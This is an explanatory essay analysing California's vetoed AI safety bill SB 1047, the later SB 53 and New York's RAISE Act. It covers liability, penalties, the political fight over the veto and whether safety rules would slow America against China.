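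The objection could be correct even if only Newsom made it. A company could train a model to design proteins for a few million dollars, and SB 1047 wouldn't have required it to check whether the proteins were toxins. The deleted clause wouldn't have helped, because a model that only designs proteins would do badly on benchmarks for general-purpose AI. To cover it, California would have needed something like Biden's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. That much computing cost about $100,000 at 2024 prices, which many university laboratories could afford, so the state would have had to regulate many of the people the bill's supporters had promised to leave alone.

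A law that applied to models according to their actual risks would also be difficult to write, because a developer would have to test each model to find out whether the law required testing. Compute is a poor measure of danger, but a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. The veto did nothing about small models and left the large ones without the bill's rules as well.

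### What could the Attorney General have done?

California's Attorney General would have enforced SB 1047 by suing developers in civil court. Suppose Larkspur, the hypothetical company whose model cost $150 million to train, releases the model without safeguards any reasonable developer would have used. Hackers then use it to do $600 million of damage to the state's water systems.

The Attorney General could ask for a civil penalty of up to $15 million, which is 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. For a later violation, the limit would be 30%, or $45 million. A court would calculate the computing cost from the market price of cloud computing at the time of training, regardless of what Larkspur had paid.

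The penalty would be only 2.5% of the damage. But the Attorney General could also sue for damages, and for punitive damages where the state's ordinary rules allow them. Damages would matter much more than the penalty to a company deciding how careful to be. If a safeguard costs $2 million and lowers the chance of the attack by one percentage point, it saves Larkspur an expected $150,000 in penalties and an expected $6 million in damages, so it is worth buying only because of the damages.

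Larkspur could also owe a penalty even if no catastrophe occurred. The bill's safety duties concerned critical harm, but the penalty applied to any violation that led to an injury, property damage or theft. Larkspur might therefore owe a penalty if it neglected its security and somebody stole a hard disk with the weights on it. A violation that put the public in imminent danger would also count. Otherwise, a developer that broke the rules would pay no penalty, according to Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024). But a court could still order it to fix a serious vulnerability or reduce a risk before it continued to sell the model.

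Larkspur couldn't have avoided liability by having its users agree to accept it, because the bill voided contract terms that shifted liability onto customers. If a company had set up subsidiaries to unreasonably limit its liability, a court could also hold the related companies jointly liable.

To decide whether Larkspur had taken reasonable care, the court would have looked at how good its safety protocol was compared with those of similar developers, whether the company had followed it, and how thoroughly it had investigated the risks. Much of this would have been familiar to judges. According to an article in Lawfare, everyone, including developers of frontier models, already has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. Ball agreed in Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* (2025), where he admitted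 that he had been confused about liability during the fight over SB 1047 and said that AI is not free from it today.

So a victim of the attack on the water systems could have sued Larkspur with or without SB 1047. The bill would mainly have let the state step in earlier and hold the company to a written protocol.

### Should the law regulate Meta or al-Qaeda?

Newsom also complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not anyone used it in a dangerous setting, for important decisions or with sensitive data. One of Alexander's anonymous sources thought this might mean that governments should regulate the uses of AI instead of the models. Under that approach, if OpenAI trained GPT-5 and a company called LegalCo fine-tuned it to do a paralegal's work, LegalCo would have most of the responsibility for safety.

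Alexander answered with an example in which the customer is al-Qaeda, which fine-tunes a model trained by Meta to use it for terrorism. If California left Meta alone and regulated al-Qaeda instead, he wasn't sure al-Qaeda would comply.

The joke makes a good point about deliberate harm. A rule for users works by threatening a penalty, and terrorists have already accepted much worse penalties than California could impose for misusing software. They are also unlikely to have $500 million to pay their victims. Meta, however, can test the model before it releases the weights, which nobody can take back afterwards. Mowshowitz made a similar objection to letting developers build dangerous models and regulating only their use. He saw no way to enforce such rules on the users, let alone on the AIs.

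It makes sense to put the responsibility on the user when the user is LegalCo rather than al-Qaeda. If LegalCo's software misses a filing deadline and a client loses his house, LegalCo knew what the software was for and could have checked its work, and the client can find and sue it. OpenAI may never have heard of the client.

Lawmakers also have more than two places to put a rule. Ball said that an AI can't make a biological weapon by itself because somebody has to manufacture it, so he wanted governments to police the difficult steps in manufacturing, for example by setting standards for the machines that make DNA. This could stop terrorists whether or not they had used AI. It would do less against a cyberattack, which needs no laboratory. Alexander later accepted part of this idea. In his post on the race with China, he wrote that biohazard laboratories and nuclear missile silos should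 strengthen their defenses against attacks by AI, but he wanted the rest of the safety rules to apply to the companies that train models.

That post also explains what he disliked about rules for users, with the Colorado AI Act of 2024 as his example. As he described it, any school, hospital or business that used AI to make decisions would have to assess each year whether it might engage in "algorithmic discrimination". It would also have to tell patients, students or job applicants that it had used AI and how, and let them appeal bad decisions. He thought algorithmic discrimination was a badly defined idea from the 2010s that made little sense for modern language models.

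His main objection was that the Colorado law put "a constant miasma of fear and bureaucracy" over small businesses and nonprofits, whereas SB 1047 would have imposed a cost on a handful of very rich companies each time they trained a model. He thought some small businesses and nonprofits would never use AI and some start-ups would fail. One big company with good lawyers might take over a whole market because customers were too afraid of the rules to try anyone else.

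Testing a model once can indeed cost less than having every business that uses it do its own assessment. If Larkspur spends $1.5 million to test its model, the result is useful to everyone who uses the model. If 10,000 businesses each spend $2,000 a year on an assessment, the total is $20 million every year. Alexander made the Colorado law sound a little broader than it was, though. As passed in 2024, it applied to important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or medical care, and it excused most firms with fewer than 50 employees from the yearly assessments.

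He also didn't suggest a better way to deal with discrimination, which wasn't his subject. A developer can test once whether its model can explain how to make nerve gas, because the answer is the same for every customer. But it can't test whether a bank in Denver will use the model to wrongly reject loan applicants, because that depends on the bank's data, its other rules and whether a human checks the result. His argument against the Colorado law is a strong complaint about cost, but it doesn't show that the state should have made developers responsible for dealing with discrimination.

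### Ball's case against developer liability

Ball opposed SB 1047 in Hyperdimensional with an analogy to computers. He was sure that the computer industry would be worse today if, when the Macintosh came out in 1984, the government had made manufacturers responsible for any major harm people did with their computers. Open-source programmers, from hobbyists to employees of giant companies, have always been able to disclaim liability for their work, and he thought this was a large part of why open-source software had succeeded. He called SB 1047 only "a light attack" on that tradition, but he expected heavier ones to follow and wanted strong evidence that this one was necessary.

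The analogy makes the bill sound harsher than it was. Apple wouldn't have been liable under a 1984 version of SB 1047 just because a bank robber planned his escape on a Macintosh. It would have had to breach one of the bill's duties, which concerned disasters rather than ordinary crime. Ball knew this, but he feared that courts wouldn't uphold the distinction. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Ball expected SB 1047 to work this way in practice, especially for open-weight models, because a good safety plan wouldn't guarantee protection. This could happen because, after a disaster, a lawyer can nearly always think of another test that would have prevented it.

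By early 2025 he had become more worried about liability in general and less about SB 1047, which he now called a liability bill, "though not strict liability". In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he explained that American software companies are unusually well protected from liability. Most liability law deals with physical harm, courts have struggled to define careful programming, and customers have to accept long contracts in which the developer takes no responsibility. No statute requires this to continue. Apple had already paid hundreds of millions of dollars over the software that managed its iPhone batteries. After some users crashed their cars, Snap faced liability for a filter that displayed how fast a user was moving. Ball wasn't sure how much longer the protection could last for AI, or that it should.

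He suggested several replacements:

- A regulator, public or private, would supervise AI developers, who would in return get complete protection from lawsuits or a firm limit on what they could lose.
- Industry would write down its best practices, and developers who followed them would have the same protection. Others could still sell their models and rely on insurance.
- AI agents would negotiate a contract for each commercial use of AI. A florist might get generous terms and a hospital strict ones.

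*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) develops a version of the first idea. Private organisations, licensed and supervised by the government, would certify developers who chose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Ball had earlier opposed a rule on developers. He still wanted to spare them from liability for misuse, but now in exchange for certification.

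One of his readers objected that contracts don't address the central question about SB 1047, because if a terrorist used Larkspur's model to release a virus, the people who got sick would never have signed a contract with Larkspur. Ball had allowed for contracts that compensate bystanders, but he also admitted that the system probably wouldn't be enough for catastrophes such as an accidental pandemic.

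In the same essay, Ball made a stronger argument against relying on liability than the one about the Macintosh. He wrote that liability gives companies only a weak reason to prevent extreme disasters, because the costs are so large that managers tend to ignore them. Bankruptcy makes this worse. If Larkspur is worth $1 billion, its owners lose the same amount in a $10 billion disaster as in a $100 billion one, so they have no financial reason to spend more on preventing the larger one. Ball thought governments might eventually need shared insurance, like the federally supported scheme for nuclear power plants, or technical standards aimed narrowly at catastrophes.

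This is awkward for both sides. The supporters of SB 1047 cared mostly about disasters too large for any developer to pay for, so they couldn't count on the threat of a lawsuit to prevent them. But if lawsuits don't work, the state has to act before the disaster, which SB 1047 tried to do with safety protocols and outside audits. Ball had thought that audits might be a good idea in the long run, but that the federal government should be in charge of them.

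The Institute for Law & AI has argued the opposite in a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Frazier. Its argument is that people disagree about how dangerous AI is, and a regulator has to settle the question before writing any rules, while liability leaves it to the people who stand to lose money. If Larkspur had to insure itself against causing a $500 million disaster, an insurer who put the chance at one in 100,000 a year would need to charge about $5,000, plus costs and profit. One who put it at one in 1,000 would need about $500,000. Larkspur would then have a good reason to run whatever tests would convince the second insurer to lower its price. The reply also questions whether a duty of reasonable care is strict enough for the most serious risks, so it favors going further than SB 1047 in the direction that Ball feared.

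Insurance works well for ordinary accidents because insurers have seen thousands of them. Ball noted that there were hardly any good quantitative models of catastrophic AI risk. An insurer might refuse to cover it, or cover it only up to a low limit and leave any losses above that uninsured.

### The laws that passed

Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, that December. Hochul had made her signature conditional on changes, and she signed an amended version that closely follows SB 53 on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

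| | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP |
| Who has the most duties | Every developer of a covered model | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| What developers can be penalised for | Violations that cause harm or imminent danger | Failing to publish or report, false statements, ignoring their own safety rules | Failing to report, false statements |
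| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who can sue | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

Both states use revenue to spare small companies. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reported that New York had originally copied SB 1047's combination of 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs. A company like Larkspur, if it trains a $150 million model but has only $40 million in revenue, would have had all the duties in SB 1047 but has only the lighter ones in SB 53. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no customers could train the most capable model in the world and still not count as a large developer.

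The revenue test also doesn't help with a dangerous model that takes less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Even if Google trained one, neither law would treat it as a frontier model. SB 53 does count compute from fine-tuning and other later training, so companies can't avoid the threshold by doing more of the work after the first training run. It also requires a state department to recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

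If Newsom had meant what he wrote about small models, neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 would have satisfied him. Yet he signed SB 53, which covers only models above the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047.

In November 2025, Alexander summarised these laws as requiring the biggest companies to publish a safety policy, test whether their models could help with mass-casualty attacks, tell the government about alarming results and not retaliate against whistleblowers. This is a fair outline, but he also listed a duty to publish the "model spec", the internal document about what a model may and may not do. The closest requirement in SB 53 is a transparency report about the model, which every frontier developer has to publish, not just the biggest. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the report has to include the model's intended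 uses and the general restrictions on using it. A company could describe these in much less detail than a model spec does.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the RAISE Act places no duties on companies that only use or host somebody else's model or build an application with it. Both states therefore put the duties on developers rather than users, as Alexander wanted.

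They were much less ambitious about harm. SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage. The law uses this definition mainly to decide what companies have to assess and report. It doesn't require them to keep a dangerous model off the market, which SB 1047 would have done.

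The penalties are smaller too. New York's amendment cut the largest penalties by nine-tenths, so a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. For a company that spends $1 billion on computing power for one model, SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of $100 million. SB 53 allows $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. SB 53's penalty is easier to incur, though, because the Attorney General doesn't have to wait for harm or imminent danger.

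Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* noted that victims can't sue under the RAISE Act itself. They have to rely on ordinary negligence law, where the new laws may still help them. Lawfare's article observed that regulations and industry standards strongly influence what courts consider careful. If a company publishes safety rules and then ignores them, its victims' lawyers can use that as evidence.

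## How did the blog explain the veto of SB 1047, and does its account hold up?

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, a day before his deadline. The following month, Astral Codex Ten published "our side of the story", an account of the political fight based mostly on what anonymous supporters of the bill told Alexander. Readers can still check a good deal of it, because the legislature records its votes, journalists reported on the lobbying, and Newsom gave his reasons in a public letter, though his real motives are much harder to check.

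### Who was on each side?

According to a New York Times report that Alexander quoted, Wiener got the idea for the bill at "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists talked about the future of AI. Three organisations co-sponsored it:

- The Center for AI Safety, whose founder, Dan Hendrycks, also advised Elon Musk's company xAI. Alexander assumed that it had provided the technical expertise.
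- Encode Justice, a youth movement that a few teenagers had started.
- Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit. It wanted California to build CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and others who can't afford to train large models. Alexander had heard that somebody made a deal to put this and the safety rules into one bill.

Alexander described SB 1047 as a way to reduce the risk of existential catastrophes, but Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, reported that Wiener and the leaders of two of the sponsoring groups were far more focused on disasters well short of human extinction.

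Other supporters included Musk and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Alexander was most excited about Musk, because opponents had presented the bill as the work of nanny-state Democrats. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also supported the bill. Alexander admitted that the union's letter to Newsom was mostly about AI copying actors' voices and taking their jobs, though a later open letter focused more on existential risk. One of his readers compared the actors to a man who opposes a highway because it would go through his house, and then becomes a passionate defender of a rare frog in its path.

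Alexander wrote that OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, xAI supported it, and Anthropic came out in support after legislators took its feedback into account. This makes Anthropic sound more enthusiastic than it was. It had asked legislators to drop most enforcement before a disaster and rely on liability afterwards, and they agreed only in part. Aaronson quotes its eventual conclusion that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) described both Anthropic and Musk as cautious supporters.

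Many opponents had claimed that the big companies secretly backed the bill because it would crush their smaller competitors. Alexander thought that opposition from three of the biggest companies proved this "exactly wrong". Their opposition is strong evidence against a plot, but it doesn't show that the bill would have been fair to small companies. As one reader pointed out, a big company might feel safe from start-ups anyway and prefer no rules at all. A better answer to the opponents is that, after June, the bill covered only models that cost over $100 million to train, so it would have affected few small companies directly.

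The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the most public campaign against the bill. Trade groups, Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, and Democratic representatives Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren also opposed it. Pelosi's opposition especially surprised Alexander. He wrote that the boring explanation was that she represents San Francisco and has many friends and donors in tech. He also mentioned her AI investments and a rumour that she wanted to stop Wiener from competing with her daughter for Pelosi's seat. He called these theories conspiratorial and gave no evidence that either had affected her decision.

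### The polls and the votes

Opponents of SB 1047 released a poll with such hostile wording that Alexander parodied it as a question about a "HORRIBLE BILL". Supporters responded with a poll that people on both sides had worded together. Californians in that poll favoured the bill by 62% to 25%, and Alexander reported strong support among Democrats, Republicans and tech workers.

The joint wording makes the second poll much more believable. But it measures what people think of a bill after a pollster has described it, and many of them had probably never heard of SB 1047. Few would choose a governor because of the bill. Newsom might reasonably have worried more about a small number of opponents who cared a great deal.

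Alexander ended his post by claiming the support of about 65% of Californians and a higher share of the legislature. His vote counts differ slightly from the official history, which FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* and BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* both reproduce.

| Vote in 2024 | Official history | Alexander's count |
|---|---|---|
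| Senate, 21 May | 32–1 | – |
| Assembly, 28 August | 48–16 | 49–15 |
| Senate, on the Assembly's changes, 29 August | 30–9 | 29–9 |

The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) lists 48 members voting for the bill and 16 against. Alexander's 49–15 adds up to the same total, so he may have used a count from before one member switched sides. Members can sometimes change their votes after a roll call, and one did that day on a cannabis bill. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gave the vote as 41–9, which leaves out 14 votes and probably came from an early count. None of these differences affects the result.

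They don't much affect his claim about the legislature either. In the final votes, 78 legislators across the two houses voted in favour, about 65% of all seats, which is no higher than his figure for the public. Excluding those who didn't vote or had no opinion, support was about 76% in the legislature and 71% in the poll.

He also wrote that the bill got through the legislature relatively smoothly, which was true until the summer. Nobody voted against it in the Senate's committees or in its first Assembly committee. Then it passed one Assembly committee by 9 to 1 in July and another by 11 to 3 in August. In the full Senate, votes against it rose from one in May to nine in August, even though legislators had weakened much of the bill in between. Seven of the 16 opponents in the Assembly were Democrats, including Evan Low, who represented part of Silicon Valley. The campaign against SB 1047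 was therefore having some success before the bill reached Newsom.

The legislature could have overridden his veto with two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate. The Senate had enough votes, but the Assembly was six short. California's legislators almost never override a governor and hadn't done so since around 1980.

### Why did Newsom veto it?

Alexander thought the reasons in the veto letter were nonsense, mainly because Newsom objected that the bill ignored small models, which hardly anyone else had complained about. But Newsom began the letter by pointing out that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A governor might well hesitate to impose new rules on such an industry even if he owed nobody a favour, a possibility Alexander didn't discuss.

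Alexander preferred what he called an ungenerous interpretation, that "Gavin Newsom is bad". His main example was Ron Conway, a billionaire investor and one of Newsom's closest allies. When Newsom faced a recall vote in 2021, Conway helped organise tech companies on his side and gave $200,000. Conway also "apparently" lobbied against SB 1047, and Alexander thought he was "plausibly" first on the list of people Newsom owed favours. Alexander suspected something similar of Reid Hoffman and Garry Tan, two other wealthy opponents of the bill, and referred readers to Politico's reporting on the lobbying.

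The friendship and the donation are facts, and some reporting supports the claim about lobbying. That Newsom vetoed the bill to repay Conway is Alexander's inference, and he admitted that he didn't fully understand why Conway cared about SB 1047. The donation was also a small part of the roughly $70 million that Newsom's side raised in 2021, though Conway's help organising other people may have been worth much more.

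The larger problem is that many motives could explain the veto. Newsom might have wanted to return a favour, hoped for future donations, worried about California's economy or trusted Pelosi's judgement. Alexander's sources could see who was lobbying Newsom but probably not which arguments persuaded him. Alexander's account is plausible, but he stated it with more confidence than the evidence supports.

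Alexander's account of the veto included a prediction. The day he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced a group of experts to help write better rules. Alexander compared Newsom's search for better regulation to O. J. Simpson's search for the real killer. He had good reason to be suspicious. According to Fortune (2024), the group's leader was Fei-Fei Li, a well-known AI researcher who had opposed SB 1047 and whose start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million. Andreessen Horowitz was one of her investors.

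This comparison turned out to be unfair. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that the group's recommendations mostly matched the policies Newsom had just vetoed, except that they hardly dealt with liability. Newsom then signed a bill based on those recommendations, so he probably hadn't appointed the group only to bury the issue. But the new law lacked the part that companies had hated most, so Alexander might still be right about whom Newsom wanted to please.

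### What did the stock market show?

Alexander argued that investors didn't believe opponents' predictions that SB 1047 would do terrible damage to the AI industry. He looked at the stocks of NVIDIA, Alphabet, Microsoft and TSMC, which makes NVIDIA's chips, on the Monday after the veto. They rose by about 0.5% on average, about as much as the NASDAQ index.

Some people objected that investors had already expected the veto. Alexander answered that the day before, prediction markets still gave the bill a 33% chance of becoming law. If investors agreed, stock prices already included about a third of the damage, and the veto should have reversed this:

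jump in price ≈ 0.33 × damage if the bill became law

For example, if the law would have destroyed 30% of the companies' value, their stocks should have risen about 10% more than the index, but they didn't.

Smaller amounts of damage are harder to rule out because stocks move every day for many reasons. Suppose the average of these four stocks typically moves about 1% more or less than the index in a day. (This is a rough guess, and NVIDIA alone often moves by two or three times as much.) A jump would then have to be about 2% before anyone could confidently tell it from noise. Since the jump is only a third of the damage, the damage would have to be about 6% of the four companies' total value of around $9 trillion, or more than $500 billion.

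| Ordinary daily noise | Smallest jump that stands out | Damage needed to cause it | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% | 3% | $270 billion |
| 1% | 2% | 6% | $540 billion |
| 1.5% | 3% | 9% | $810 billion |

So the test can rule out a disaster for these companies, but it can't distinguish a harmless bill from one that would have cost them $200 billion. The costs people seriously expected were much lower. If the law had cost Alphabet $100 million a year forever, investors might have valued the loss at $2 billion, or 0.1% of the company. The veto would then have raised its stock by about 0.03%, too little to notice.

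The choice of companies further weakens the test, because Alphabet earned most of its money from advertising and Microsoft sold office software and cloud computing. Suppose AI made up a tenth of their value and the law would have destroyed half of that. Even this catastrophe for AI would have cost the companies only 5% of their value, and the veto would have raised their stocks by about 1.7%.

OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-ups that critics worried about weren't publicly traded. Alexander answered that damage to start-ups would have hurt NVIDIA, which sells them chips, and that NVIDIA had risen by less than the index. But suppose start-ups bought a tenth of NVIDIA's chips and the law would have cut those purchases by a fifth. NVIDIA would have lost 2% of its sales, and the veto would have raised its stock by about 0.7%, much less than it moves on a typical day.

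To show that a single Californian law can move stocks, Alexander wrote that Uber's stock rose 35% when Californians voted to relax the state's rules on gig workers. The stock rose about 15% the day after the November 2020 vote, and the 35% seems to cover roughly a week when the whole market was going up. Even a 15% rise would be easy to see, but Uber's entire business depended on its drivers. The comparison is good evidence that SB 1047 didn't threaten the big companies in the same way. It doesn't rule out that cautious lawyers would have stopped companies from releasing open-weight models, since Meta gave its models away and might have lost very little by keeping them private.

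Alexander's optimism raises another difficulty. He told readers to expect a victory the next year or soon afterwards. If investors expected the same, they would have thought the veto only delayed the damage, and stocks should have risen by even less than a third of that damage.

### Was he fair to the opponents?

Alexander called Andreessen Horowitz's campaign confrontational and dishonest, and said that "trolls" had accused Hendrycks of having a conflict of interest. In the comments, one reader complained that Alexander hadn't mentioned the objections of LeCun or Andrew Ng, another prominent AI researcher. A second reader thought the post treated everyone on the other side as evil and venal, and unsubscribed.

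Other readers defended him. He had said at the start that the post would cover only the political fight, and had linked to his earlier explainer for the arguments about the bill. One reader compared the post to an essay on how a candidate should run her campaign, which doesn't have to prove that she deserves to win.

This is a good defence of leaving out a full debate. But Alexander was trying to explain why people opposed the bill, and he wrote mainly about their money and their friends. Some opponents had reasons that would have led them to oppose it anyway, and a political history that omits these reasons makes corruption look like a better explanation than it is.

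He did have grounds for accusing some opponents of misleading people. Lovely reported that Andreessen Horowitz said developers would have to certify that their models could not cause harm, but under the bill's wording, "reasonable assurance" didn't mean certainty. After legislators had narrowed the shutdown rule, Li wrote that it would devastate open source. Her claim was wrong, though she may have been relying on an old version of the bill.

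Alexander also made a mistake about his own side, writing that Hendrycks had given away about $20 million in AI company stock after being attacked. He corrected this in a footnote, which says that Hendrycks had given up a much less valuable stake in Gray Swan, an AI safety company, and that Hendrycks said he had separately turned down $20 million of xAI stock. Critics who weren't trolls could reasonably have asked about Hendrycks's stake in a safety company while he was campaigning for a safety law.

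Some readers had the same suspicion about Musk, who they thought would benefit from a law that hurt his Californian competitors. Their argument was unconvincing because the bill applied to anyone who did business in California, including xAI.

Two of the better objections to the bill appeared in the comments under Aaronson's post supporting it. Nick Moran pointed out that developers remained responsible for copies of a model that somebody else had combined with other software, however much that person spent. For example, a criminal could ask a harmless coding model to suggest thousands of small changes to a program, then use separate software to pick out the ones that made it a better cyberattack. The developer couldn't test for this in advance if the other software didn't exist yet. Aaronson answered that the bill would be useless without a rule on modified copies, since anybody can cheaply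 remove a model's safeguards. That is true of fine-tuning, but it doesn't really help with Moran's example, where the developer would have had to rely on a court agreeing that it had taken reasonable care.

A commenter called Neil worried that the bill would make every company's safety plan the same. After a disaster, a company's best defence would be that it had done what everybody else did, so companies would copy each other and share any weakness in the plan. This is a serious problem for a law meant to prevent disasters nobody has seen before. However, companies might copy each other without a law too, and the bill would at least have made careless companies copy a safety plan.

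### Should the safety movement join the left?

After the veto, some supporters of SB 1047 warned the tech companies that they had rejected the best deal they would ever get. The supporters said that moderates who liked Silicon Valley had written this bill, and that anti-tech socialists would write the next one. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast popular with effective altruists, asked whether people worried about extinction should join with unions, actors and campaigners against disinformation to support one enormous AI bill.

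Dean Ball asked them not to. He considered the AI safety movement a long-term friend of people who want technological progress, since most of its members like science and distrust heavy government intervention. He thought it could easily turn into a general movement against AI, and admitted that this "could even work" because so many voters dislike the technology. But he wanted both sides to look for a compromise. He suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller bills on outside audits, whistleblower protection and transparency, and expected that a real effort on any one of these would produce something sensible.

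Alexander wasn't persuaded. He wrote that supporters had already watered down the bill, and that the big tech companies had ignored the concessions and lied about what was left. "That already was the compromise", he wrote, quoting a socialist saying. He saw no reason to offer a slightly weaker version unless Ball could point to a group of opponents who would accept it.

Some evidence supports this. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin described changes that Wiener had made after talking to companies, academics and open-source developers. The changes helped win over Anthropic, but OpenAI came out against the bill around the same time, and Google and Meta continued to oppose it. A concession can still be worthwhile if it wins over a few legislators or a governor, even if the loudest opponents remain opposed.

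Alexander had also become more hopeful about the left. He used to think socialists would never accept an alliance with people like him, but two socialist magazines had covered SB 1047 sympathetically. A writer in *Jacobin* summed up the fight as "capitalism versus humanity". The editor of *Current Affairs* said he had dismissed much of the talk about AI as hype until he used the technology himself. Alexander thought socialists and the AI safety movement were starting to agree on dangers that fall between today's problems and superintelligence, such as bioterrorism. He also thought the safety movement's fight with tech companies had shown socialists that it wasn't secretly working for those companies.

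This is fairly thin evidence of a change on the left. Alexander acknowledged in a footnote that Garrison Lovely, who wrote the *Jacobin* article, was already an effective altruist, but still considered the magazine's decision to publish it significant.

Alexander didn't want the movement to become socialist. He compared the alliance to the one with the Soviet Union against the Nazis, which left America a capitalist democracy. He suggested taking whichever deal was better, Ball's or the socialists'. The wartime comparison leaves out Ball's main worry. Military allies can keep separate aims, but a coalition has to agree on the text of a bill. If unions wanted strict rules on every business that uses AI, the safety movement might have to support the kind of law that Alexander disliked in Colorado.

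### Did the victory come?

Alexander ended by predicting that "Next year we'll get the actual policy victory", or if not, the year after or the year after that. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

The forecast of when California would pass a safety law was impressively accurate, although the extra years made it hard to disprove quickly. But SB 53 didn't make companies liable for catastrophes or stop them from releasing dangerous models. Early in September, legislators also removed the requirement for outside audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the annual revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. SB 53 was much weaker than SB 1047, which Alexander had said was already a compromise.

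It also came about more as Ball had suggested than as Alexander had. Wiener based the bill on the recommendations of Newsom's experts and kept mostly the parts about transparency and whistleblowers. By September, Ball thought there was about a 75% chance that Newsom would sign it that month. He doubted it would do much about most people's worries about AI, but he told Transformer that it could still be worth doing. So at least one important opponent of SB 1047, the governor, would accept a weaker bill.

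Alexander was closer to the truth about the companies. They complained less in public this time but still lobbied against the bill, now because of paperwork, trade secrets and the trouble of following different state laws. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European Union's AI code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Calvin, who by then worked for Encode, said that some of these people were "just never going to be happy".

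It is hard to know how much SB 1047 helped SB 53 pass. Wiener had learned from the earlier fight which parts companies would oppose most, and Newsom was under pressure after the veto to produce something of his own. The threat of an alliance with the left may have made a modest bill look more attractive. SB 53 also benefited when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposal by congressional Republicans to block states from regulating AI. If the proposal had survived, Newsom might have had no safety bill worth signing that year.

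## Would safety rules cost America its lead over China?

In November 2025, soon after Newsom signed SB 53, Alexander addressed another common objection to safety laws, that they would slow American companies down and let China win the race to build advanced AI. He accepted for the sake of argument that there was a race and that America should win it. He concluded that the rules under discussion would cost companies too little to affect the result, and that they might even help America.

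### Compute, models and applications

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander divided the race into three layers: compute, models, and the applications people build with them, from internet search to weapons. He thought America had about ten times as much compute as China and was therefore also ahead on models. He thought China was most likely to win on applications, because it already beats America at most kinds of advanced manufacturing and its government can override worries about lost jobs or copyright.

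He believed the Chinese government had planned around this. It would spend about ten years catching up on chips. Meanwhile, smuggled chips and stolen techniques would keep its models only a year or two behind, and it would use them in factories, drones and missile-targeting systems while America's better models answered questions in data centres. Some observers call this plan "fast follow". If they are right, a rule that slightly slows the training of American models affects the part of the race where America can most easily absorb a delay. A rule like Colorado's would hurt America's position more because it slows down applications.

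The evidence for the plan is thin. Alexander wrote in a footnote that this part came mostly from personal conversations. Rohit Krishnan, who writes the blog Strange Loop Canon, replied in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that the argument relied too much on what Chinese leaders currently believe. Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, has said he believes in superintelligence, and the Chinese government can redirect enormous amounts of money once it changes its mind.

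Alexander had already mentioned Liang as an exception. In the comments under Krishnan's post, he added that Beijing was rumoured to be making its AI companies use Chinese chips even when better Western ones were available. A government that expected superintelligence within five years would probably not do that. In 2026 Beijing kept out most of the American chips it could have bought, which fits his account, though it might decide differently in a few years.

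Alexander also expected America's advantage to run out. He thought China would compete seriously on compute from about 2035 and then probably pull ahead, because of its factories, energy supply and cheaper chips. He admitted he had no great plan for this.

### From ten to 9.8

He based his cost estimate on METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models for dangerous abilities. He guessed that they spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. A big company would have to pay higher salaries, so he estimated that the same work would cost it $25 million. He thought GPT-6 would probably cost $25–75 billion to train, so the testing would cost at most a thousandth as much as the training.

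People at AI labs told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1% of training costs overall. He then added perhaps another 1% for the next round of rules, which he expected to include outside audits and a way to verify where chips are. If America could train a model ten times as large as China's best before these rules, afterwards it could train one

10 / 1.02 ≈ 9.8

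times as large.

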